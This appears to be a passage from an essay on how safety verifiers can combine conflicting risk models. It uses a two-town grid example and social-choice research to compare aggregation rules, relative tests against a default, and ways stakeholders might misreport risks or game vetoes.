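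*Belief-consistent Pareto dominance* proposes a middle course: the shared belief must match the parties' beliefs about any event on which they all agree. Suppose A and B both think there is a 0.1% chance that the storm will miss both towns. Every permitted belief then gives a 99.9% chance that it hits at least one of them, so at least one town faces a risk of about 50% or more and the no-crews policy fails. But if A said 0.1% and B said 0.2%, the requirement, taken literally, would not constrain the shared belief about that event.

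The belief-neutral standard carries over better. If each town's risk must be within its threshold under every mixture of the parties' models, the result is the full cross-check. Brunnermeier and colleagues also offer a version that adds up everyone's utility, but it is unsuitable for safety thresholds. It could approve a policy that was certain to cut off B's town if A's town saved enough money, which is the kind of exchange B's threshold is meant to prevent.

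They also assume that the planner is sure some people's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and set aside honest differences in prior beliefs. A and B may differ in that honest way. The argument against spurious unanimity still applies to them, because Gilboa and colleagues make it for perfectly rational people.

A trade also affects mainly the people who choose to make it, but A and B can't each have their own grid policy. Gilboa and colleagues draw the same distinction. They consider the averaging of beliefs and utilities in the 2004 theorem more relevant to decisions that a country has to make for everyone at once, such as whether to use nuclear power. A grid policy is much closer to that kind of decision than to a bet on oil.

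### Which beliefs must society keep?

A and B may each consider a range of probabilities plausible. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study how society should combine such ranges. In their model, a person judges option X at least as good as option Y only if this is true under every probability the person finds plausible. Otherwise the person withholds judgment, much as a verifier would refuse a certificate.

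The ordinary Pareto condition ignores people who withhold judgment, so Kurata and Nakamura also require that if nobody judges X to be at least as good as Y, society shouldn't either. They prove that when people's values differ enough, this requirement forces society to ignore everyone's values except one person's. The only exception is that society may count several people's values if those people all hold the same single, precise belief.

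For example, a reform would give one politician, Ann, 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and give another politician, Bob, the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. They agree that the probability of Ann's good state is between 20% and 80%. Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the probability is 80%, and Bob expects the same gain if it is 20%, so neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. Under the new condition, society therefore can't judge it to be at least as good either. But the reform leaves them 40 worse off in total in either state, so a society that counts them equally must prefer the status quo. Their unanimity is therefore spurious even though they have identical beliefs.

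Kurata and Nakamura then restrict the condition to options on which nobody's values conflict. Society's utility must still be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and its set of beliefs now has a lower limit. For any combination of plausible beliefs, one from each person, the set must contain at least one weighted average of them. The earlier *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) sets an upper limit by allowing society to hold only weighted averages of individual beliefs.

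Suppose the reform now gives both Ann and Bob 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 70%. Ann's range is 60–80% and Bob's is 20–30%, so neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. The 2016 result would allow society to keep only Ann's highest figure, 80%, and adopt the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's theorem rules this out, because 80% isn't an average of, say, 60% and 30%. Any single figure from 30% to 60% would satisfy the theorem, since it lies between every figure in Ann's range and every figure in Bob's.

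The theorem doesn't require society to keep every individual's belief. If A and B each have one precise model, there is only one combination of models, and any weighted mixture satisfies the theorem, even one that gives A's model all the weight. In that case, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the every-model rule to the mixture rule. It is more restrictive when the parties' ranges overlap. Suppose A puts the chance of a hard winter at 10–30% and B puts it at 20–50%. Society must then keep every figure from 20% to 30%, because the only average of 25% and 25% is 25%, and likewise for every other shared figure. A verifier that tested the policy at only one compromise figure would break the condition.

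Kurata and Nakamura also examine a condition very like the full cross-check. Each person compares two options using everyone's beliefs in turn, while keeping their own values. If everyone prefers the same option under every set of beliefs, society must prefer it too. Billot and Qu (2021) developed this idea in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* for people with single, precise beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society meets their version exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its beliefs are weighted averages of the individuals' beliefs. It is therefore safe to respect agreement that holds under everyone's beliefs.

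By the same algebra, if a policy passes the full cross-check, any weighted average of the parties' risks, under any mixture of their models, is no higher than the same weighted average of their thresholds. But a policy that fails the cross-check may still be acceptable. The one-crew policy fails it and still satisfies both towns under many mixtures.

Parties may also be unsure what they count as harm. B, for example, might not know how long a power cut has to last before it is unacceptable. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a parallel result for people who consider several utility functions plausible. For every way of choosing one utility function from each person, society must keep at least one weighted sum of the chosen functions. Testing a policy against only the mildest definition of harm that each party considers plausible would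 generally not meet this requirement.

### Does consent settle the matter?

Both towns accepted the no-crews policy, so it may seem presumptuous for a verifier to overrule them. People often take risks on their own judgment that others think are mistaken.

Gayer and colleagues give an example that supports this reply. Ada plans to work 16 hours a day for three years to build a company, and she is 90% sure it will succeed. Her investor, Babbage, puts the chance at 30%. That is high enough to make the investment worthwhile for him, but he thinks Ada is making a mistake and would advise his own daughter against doing the same. The deal passes the no-betting standard but may fail the unanimity standard. Yet few people would want a regulator to stop Ada because Babbage is less optimistic than she is.

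There is also a formal argument against intervening. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator that may block trades and proposes three requirements. The regulator shouldn't object to a trade between people with identical beliefs. If it doesn't object to several unrelated trades of that kind, it shouldn't object to them in combination. And if it accepts two unrelated trades in combination, it should accept each one alone. The only policy that meets all three requirements is to allow every trade.

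This result is awkward for anyone who wants to ban bets, but it probably doesn't carry over to safety thresholds. A threshold can violate the requirement about combinations even when everyone agrees on the facts. If two unrelated policies each expose the same town to a 0.8% risk, each passes a 1% limit, but together they create a risk of about 1.6%. A regulator that limits total risk must be able to reject the combination.

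Consent is a stronger reason to accept the one-crew policy than the no-crews policy. With one crew, A accepts a risk to its own town that B considers too high. If B could veto that choice, B would control a risk that falls on A. With no crews, everyone's model implies that one of the towns will lose power, and each town consents only because it expects the other to lose it.

Brunnermeier and colleagues use a similar idea to extend the libertarian principle that people may do as they like if they don't harm others. When beliefs conflict, they judge the harm a choice does to others by the chooser's beliefs. Under A's own model, the no-crews policy is almost certain to cut off B's town. B has agreed to the policy, but A has to believe that B did so by mistake.

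Even if the towns are entitled to make this bet, the verifier shouldn't certify it as safe. Readers would take a certificate for the no-crews policy to mean that the risk to each town was at most 1%, and no single model supports that claim. The verifier could accurately report that each town accepted the risk it believed it was taking. Gilboa and colleagues take a similar position on the duel. They argue that society shouldn't treat the gentlemen's agreement as a justification, but they don't claim that the gentlemen should be stopped from fighting.

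Consent also means less when the person giving it is deciding for others. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is particularly strong for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. A town council is in a similar position. It may accept the no-crews policy because of its own forecast, although many residents would find B's forecast more convincing and they are the ones who would go without heating.

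The verifier could test how firm a party's consent is by showing it the results of the full cross-check. If A learns that the risk to A's town is 99.5% under B's model, and that B is relying on this, A may want to recheck B's forecast before agreeing. If A still accepts the policy, its consent is at least informed.

The parties could also combine the two tests. Each party could waive the cross-check for harm to itself, but not a joint limit on the chance that anyone is harmed. Suppose the joint limit is 5% and must hold under every party's model. With no crews, the chance that one of the towns loses power for a week is 100% under both models, so the policy fails. With one crew, the chance is about 0.8% under A's model and 3.0% under B's, so the policy passes if A waives the cross-check. The joint limit would also reject the policy that passed the full cross-check even though it was certain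 to harm one of a hundred towns.

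## Whom does each rule favour, and how can a party exploit it?

So far, A and B have reported exactly what they believe. But each can work out which policies a rule will pass, and the result may affect their money or convenience. Even when everyone is honest, each rule favours some parties over others.

### Who gains when everyone is honest

A shared model favours whoever can build one, document it and defend it against experts. Similarly, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, AI risk management in general is heading towards methods that fit the workflows and expertise of powerful organisations, such as large technology companies, and that don't reduce harm enough.

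The modeller can keep this advantage while appearing to compromise. If A drafts the shared model and wants policy 1 (batteries) to pass, it could raise the failure rate from its own 2% to 10%. Policy 1 would still qualify, because 0.10 × 0.10 is exactly 1%. A could also dismiss some objections as technically impossible to meet. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that developers choosing an AI system's architecture can easily use technical requirements to justify disregarding public opinion. A's engineers could similarly tell B that their software can't represent severe cold.

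A mixture favours the parties with the most weight. Under the 80/20 mixture, policy 1 passes although B puts its risk at four times the limit. If every party gets equal weight, A can raise its share from one-half to four-fifths by registering three subsidiaries as separate parties, and policy 1 then qualifies. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, discuss "false-name-proofness", the property that nobody can benefit from taking part several times under different names. The mixture rule lacks this property, but the every-model rule has it, because adding a second copy of A's model rules out no further policies.

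The every-model rule favours whichever party is most pessimistic about the policy under test, which is party A for gas and party B for batteries. It also favours anyone who prefers the default policy, since one objection keeps that policy in place.

### A safer policy that the every-model rule blocks

Suppose the grid's present system has a blackout risk of 0.9% by A's model and 2.5% by B's. Policy 3 is again unavailable, and the parties have ruled out lotteries. Policy 4 (mostly batteries) has risks of 0.5% and 1.3%, so each party thinks it would cut the risk by almost half. The every-model rule rejects it because 1.3% is above the limit, so the present system stays in place, although B considers it nearly twice as dangerous as policy 4. Over ten seasons, B would expect a 22% chance of at least one blackout under the present system and 12% under policy 4.

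The present system would fail the same test, but nobody has to put it through the test. A company that makes money from that system can therefore protect it without lying, as long as one party honestly holds a pessimistic model. The grid's record probably won't settle which model is right, because thirty seasons without a blackout would be unsurprising under both (76% likely under A's and 47% under B's).

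### Testing a policy against the default

A relative test would avoid this result. A new policy π passes if r_i(π) ≤ r_i(d) for every party i, where d is the default policy. The next table includes policy 3 for comparison.

| Policy | Change in risk, A's model | Change in risk, B's model | At most 1% in every model | No riskier than the default in any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Batteries | −0.86 points | +1.5 points | Fail | Fail |
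| 2. Gas | +0.9 points | −2.1 points | Fail | Fail |
| 3. Half and half | −0.1 points | −1.6 points | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Mostly batteries | −0.4 points | −1.2 points | Fail | Pass |

The default always passes its own test, so at least one policy always qualifies. A policy that passes is also no riskier than the default under any weighted mixture of the models.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studies this kind of test for a company that has data from its current strategy but only an inaccurate model of what another strategy would do. It looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the current one across all models within a known margin of error. On the grid, policy 4 improves on the default by at least 0.4 percentage points under either model, and policy 3 by at least 0.1. This criterion would therefore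 select policy 4, whereas minimising worst-case risk would select policy 3.

They stress that both sides of the comparison must use the same model. A common alternative compares the new policy's worst case with the default's best case. On the grid, this test would compare B's 1.3% for policy 4 with A's 0.9% for the default, and reject a policy that both parties think is safer than the default. Even the default would fail if tested against itself, because its worst case is 2.5% and its best case is 0.9%.

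Petrik and colleagues' method can also combine the two policies, using the new one where the model is reliable and the old one elsewhere. For example, the grid could use the new controller in ordinary weather and return to present procedures in a hard frost, when A and B disagree most. Searching for the best policy is NP-hard in general, and with their large sets of models, even finding the worst case for a given policy is NP-hard. But with a short list of parties' models, checking a policy takes only two runs per party, one for the policy and one for the default.

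Parties can sometimes agree on a comparison even when they disagree about the level of risk. A's and B's estimates of the present system's risk differ by a factor of almost three, yet both expect policy 4 to cut that risk by nearly half. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody can establish the correct outcomes for either, perhaps because they are too costly to check or take too long to appear.

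In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann wants the programme's specification language to express conditions such as an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This matches the relative test if doing nothing means leaving the present operators in charge and the bound allows no increase in risk. If doing nothing meant that nobody controlled the grid, a blackout would be almost certain and all four policies would look like great improvements. If the bound allowed an increase of one percentage point over present operation, the gas policy would qualify, although A thinks it would double the risk.

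### When the default is itself dangerous

The relative test no longer guarantees that a qualifying policy is safe. If the present system had a blackout risk of 20% by A's model and 30% by B's, a policy with risks of 19% and 29% would pass. The parties could limit this by adding a ceiling on risk, such as 2% under every model. Policy 4 would still qualify. But if the present system is very dangerous, the ceiling could block a large improvement, which is the problem the relative test was meant to solve.

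A party can also exploit the test by letting the present system decay. If poor maintenance raised the default's risks to 2% and 4.5%, all four policies would pass, including the ones that A and B each consider most dangerous. The parties can prevent this by recording the default's risks before anyone proposes a replacement.

The baseline can also shift if each new policy becomes the default for the next one. Suppose each year's controller may add up to 0.2 percentage points to the risk of the controller before it. After ten years, the risk under B's model could rise from 2.5% to 4.5%, even though every controller passed. If the parties allow any increase, they should measure it from a fixed starting point and state it in percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains the need for percentage points by noting that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5%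 rise in shark attack deaths.

Shifting baselines are already common among AI developers. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' systems as a baseline. Some of these frameworks allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a rival's similarly capable system has weaker ones, on the grounds that the total risk would hardly change. Williams and colleagues reply that a company often can't verify how good a rival's safeguards are, and that some harms, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of users. They contrast this approach with GAMAB (the initials are French), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

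*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also take into account the risks they expect competitors to create, each could be reckless partly because it expects the others to be. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from baselines that include the riskiest systems already available. Measured against the second kind, every new system can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, because every provider scored below 25% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) on defining its risk tolerance in terms that external parties can verify.

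Some harms have no useful baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without AI before estimating what AI adds, but notes that this works differently for scenarios where people lose control of an AI, which have no baseline. If the default risk of such a harm is zero, the relative test becomes a zero threshold and rejects every policy with any risk.

### Misreporting a risk

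Under the every-model rule, any party can block any policy by reporting a risk above the threshold. B's honest estimate of the risk of policy 3 is 0.9%, but B could block the policy by reporting 1.01%. An auditor would be unlikely to detect such a small exaggeration.

The mixture rule requires a larger one. With weights of 80/20, policy 4 fails only if

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × (B's report) > 1%,

so B has to report more than 3% instead of 1.3%. A could block the same policy by reporting just over 0.925% instead of 0.5%. Because A has four times the weight, it needs only a quarter of B's exaggeration in percentage points.

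B can still veto any policy under this mixture by reporting a risk above 5% (the threshold divided by B's weight), whatever A reports. Understating a risk is less effective. With equal weights, A can't get policy 1 approved even by claiming that its risk is zero.

Exaggeration is harder if parties must submit a full model instead of a number for each policy. Suppose nearly all of B's 1.3% risk estimate for policy 4 comes from both battery banks failing. To get 3%, B would have to raise the failure rate in its model from 20% to about 30%. That would also increase its risk estimate for policy 1 from 4% to about 9%, and B would have to defend both figures. Under the mixture rule, the exaggerated model would lose weight faster whenever a battery bank got through a hard season.

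A party can misuse the relative test too by misstating the default's risk. B could block policy 4 by claiming that the present system has a 1.2% risk instead of 2.5%. The same models should therefore estimate the risk of both the default and the new policies, so that any change B makes to the first estimate also affects the others.

### Medians and what the parties want

The median is a common defence against exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an AI system's response from 0 to 10. Two rate it 6 and the third thinks it deserves 3, so the average would be 5 if everyone rated honestly. By giving it 0 instead, the third person can lower the average to 4, which is closer to 3. The median is 6 whether the third person gives it 3 or 0.

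Bachmann and colleagues discuss an earlier decision, how to set the numerical thresholds that an AI system must meet before deployment. They suggest median-based procedures, which they say can limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. For example, if five stakeholders want limits of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 3%, the median is 1%, and the most cautious stakeholder can't lower it by asking for 0.0001%. But the stakeholders must also decide what to measure, such as the chance of a blackout or the number of homes it cuts off, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing the measures and thresholds together. They also leave open who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each should have. A could exploit either gap by registering its subsidiaries as stakeholders.

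Taking the median of the parties' risk estimates limits the influence of a lone exaggerator, but it also ignores a lone party who is right. A party can still manipulate the result. Suppose five parties put a policy's risk at 0.4%, 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.2% and 1.3%. The median is 0.9%, so the policy passes. If the second party changes its report from 0.8% to 50%, the median becomes 1.2% and the policy fails.

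Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, study decisions that depend on the probability of crossing some threshold, such as a volcanic eruption above a given size. They look for rules under which no expert can bring the combined probability closer to their own estimate by misreporting it. For a single probability, a theorem Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 shows that the rules of this kind that treat n experts equally are those that take the median of the experts' n estimates and n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantom voters. If one phantom is at 0 and the other n are at 100%, the median is always the highest estimate, so the every-model rule is one of these rules.

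Laraki and Varloot also single out a rule that behaves like an average when every expert is certain of one outcome. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, and n equally weighted parties, it places the phantoms at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. If ten such parties all put the risk below 10%, the median of their estimates and the phantoms is again the highest estimate. So at the low risks that matter for a safety threshold, this rule is also the every-model rule.

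The theorem that the every-model rule resists misreporting assumes that B wants the combined figure to be as close as possible to the 0.9% it believes. B would then gain nothing by reporting 1.01%, because the false report moves the figure away from 0.9%. But if B owns a gas plant and wants policy 3 rejected, any figure above 1% will do, and B can block the policy by changing its report from 0.9% to 1.01%. Laraki and Varloot mention controversies over conflicts of interest on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows the committees' recommendations about 70% of the time. An adviser with money in a drug company may care more about the decision than about the accuracy of the estimate.

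### Making false reports costly

**Scoring predictions.** The parties could reward accurate forecasts with a "proper" scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities (*Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, 2018). One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Such scores do little to deter false reports about rare harms. If B believes that policy 4 has a 1.3% risk but reports 3%, its expected score falls by only about 0.006. For the false report to cost B £1 million on average, each point would have to be worth about £160 million, and an honest B would then lose about £690 million in a season with a blackout. Also, if the false report blocks policy 4, the policy never runs and nobody can score the forecast.

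Predictions about individual batteries work better, because batteries fail more often than whole grids and the parties can observe battery failures on neighbouring grids whichever policy they choose. If B has to exaggerate the failure rate from 20% to 30%, it loses about eight times as much per season when scored on two battery banks as when scored on blackouts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision. Offsetting that stake requires a good estimate of its size, which B may prefer to keep private. Laraki and Varloot don't use payments, because the events they consider may be far in the future or catastrophic.

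An **evidence standard** for admitting models would catch crude exaggerations, but it would not catch B's 30%, because records from severe winters are lacking. It also tends to favour whoever holds the records. A grid operator with all the maintenance logs can meet almost any standard, while a town without them may not be able to. The standard should therefore require that every party has access to the same data, and it should test low estimates as strictly as high ones.

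Poorer parties may also need **independent modelling help**. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators with enough expertise could represent the wider public. A levy on whoever proposes a policy could pay for this, if the proposer doesn't choose the experts. The levy's managers could check the experts' work by planting errors in it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tried this on one of its cybersecurity reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he had to estimate, along with the reasons for them.

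Help with modelling does little about a party that gains from a dangerous policy and can leave others to bear the harm. Ammann asks how to mitigate such downsides instead of leaving them as "externalities" that fall on other people. One answer is **liability**. Suppose A agrees to pay £100 million if policy 1 causes a blackout. If A really believes the risk is 0.04%, it expects the promise to cost £40,000 on average. If A secretly agrees with B's estimate of 4%, it expects to pay £4 million. A's willingness to accept liability is therefore some evidence that its low estimate is sincere.

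But liability deters only a party that can pay. If A has only £10 million, a 4% risk costs it at most £400,000 on average, and B's town bears the rest of the loss. Insurance could cover the difference, and an insurer would have its own reasons to examine A's model, but no payment fully makes up for deaths. It is also hard to hold B liable for a false veto, because nobody can observe whether policy 4 would have prevented a blackout that happened under the default.

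### When the harm falls on the objector

A veto looks fairer if the objector is the one who would suffer. Suppose an error in A's model could cause a blackout that would leave B's town without heating but cost A only a day's revenue. Most people think a surgeon needs a patient's consent even if the surgeon understands the risks better, and B could reasonably argue that A's engineers need its consent too. A veto also gives a small town bargaining power. B could ask for a third battery bank or guaranteed emergency heating before it accepts the policy, whereas a party with 20% of the weight in a mixture might get neither.

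The argument is weaker if the default endangers other people. Suppose a blackout would also cut off a third town, C, whose model agrees with A's that policy 4 is safer than the present system. B's veto then leaves C with a risk from the default that it never accepted and can't veto. B has a good claim to refuse a risk to its own town, but that doesn't justify letting it set the level of risk for every town.

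The parties could instead each have a limited veto. Bachmann and colleagues mention the proportional veto core, which Moulin introduced in 1981, as a way for stakeholders to rule out undesirable AI architectures without fully controlling the final choice. The larger a group's share of the voters, the more options it can block. With two parties and the four original policies, each party alone can block only its least favourite. A blocks gas and B blocks batteries, which leaves policies 3 and 4. If the default replaces policy 3 on the list, only policy 4 survives, because both parties consider the default riskier and can block it together.

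A party can get round rationed vetoes by adding near-identical options to the list. Suppose A proposes three nearly identical battery policies alongside gas and policy 4. Each party can now block two of the five options. B blocks two of the battery policies, A blocks gas and policy 4, and the third battery policy wins. Conitzer and colleagues call near-identical options "clones", and expect them to be common when the options are chatbot responses. Controllers that differ only in a setting or two would be just as easy to produce. The veto core also doesn't account for the 1% limit, so the parties can use it to help choose a policy but not to certify that the policy is safe.

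The parties could also keep the every-model rule but let a party waive its own objection. By B's own estimate, policy 4 would reduce the risk to its town from 2.5% to 1.3%, so an honest B that cared only about blackouts would waive the limit. If B refuses, the others can ask what it wants instead.
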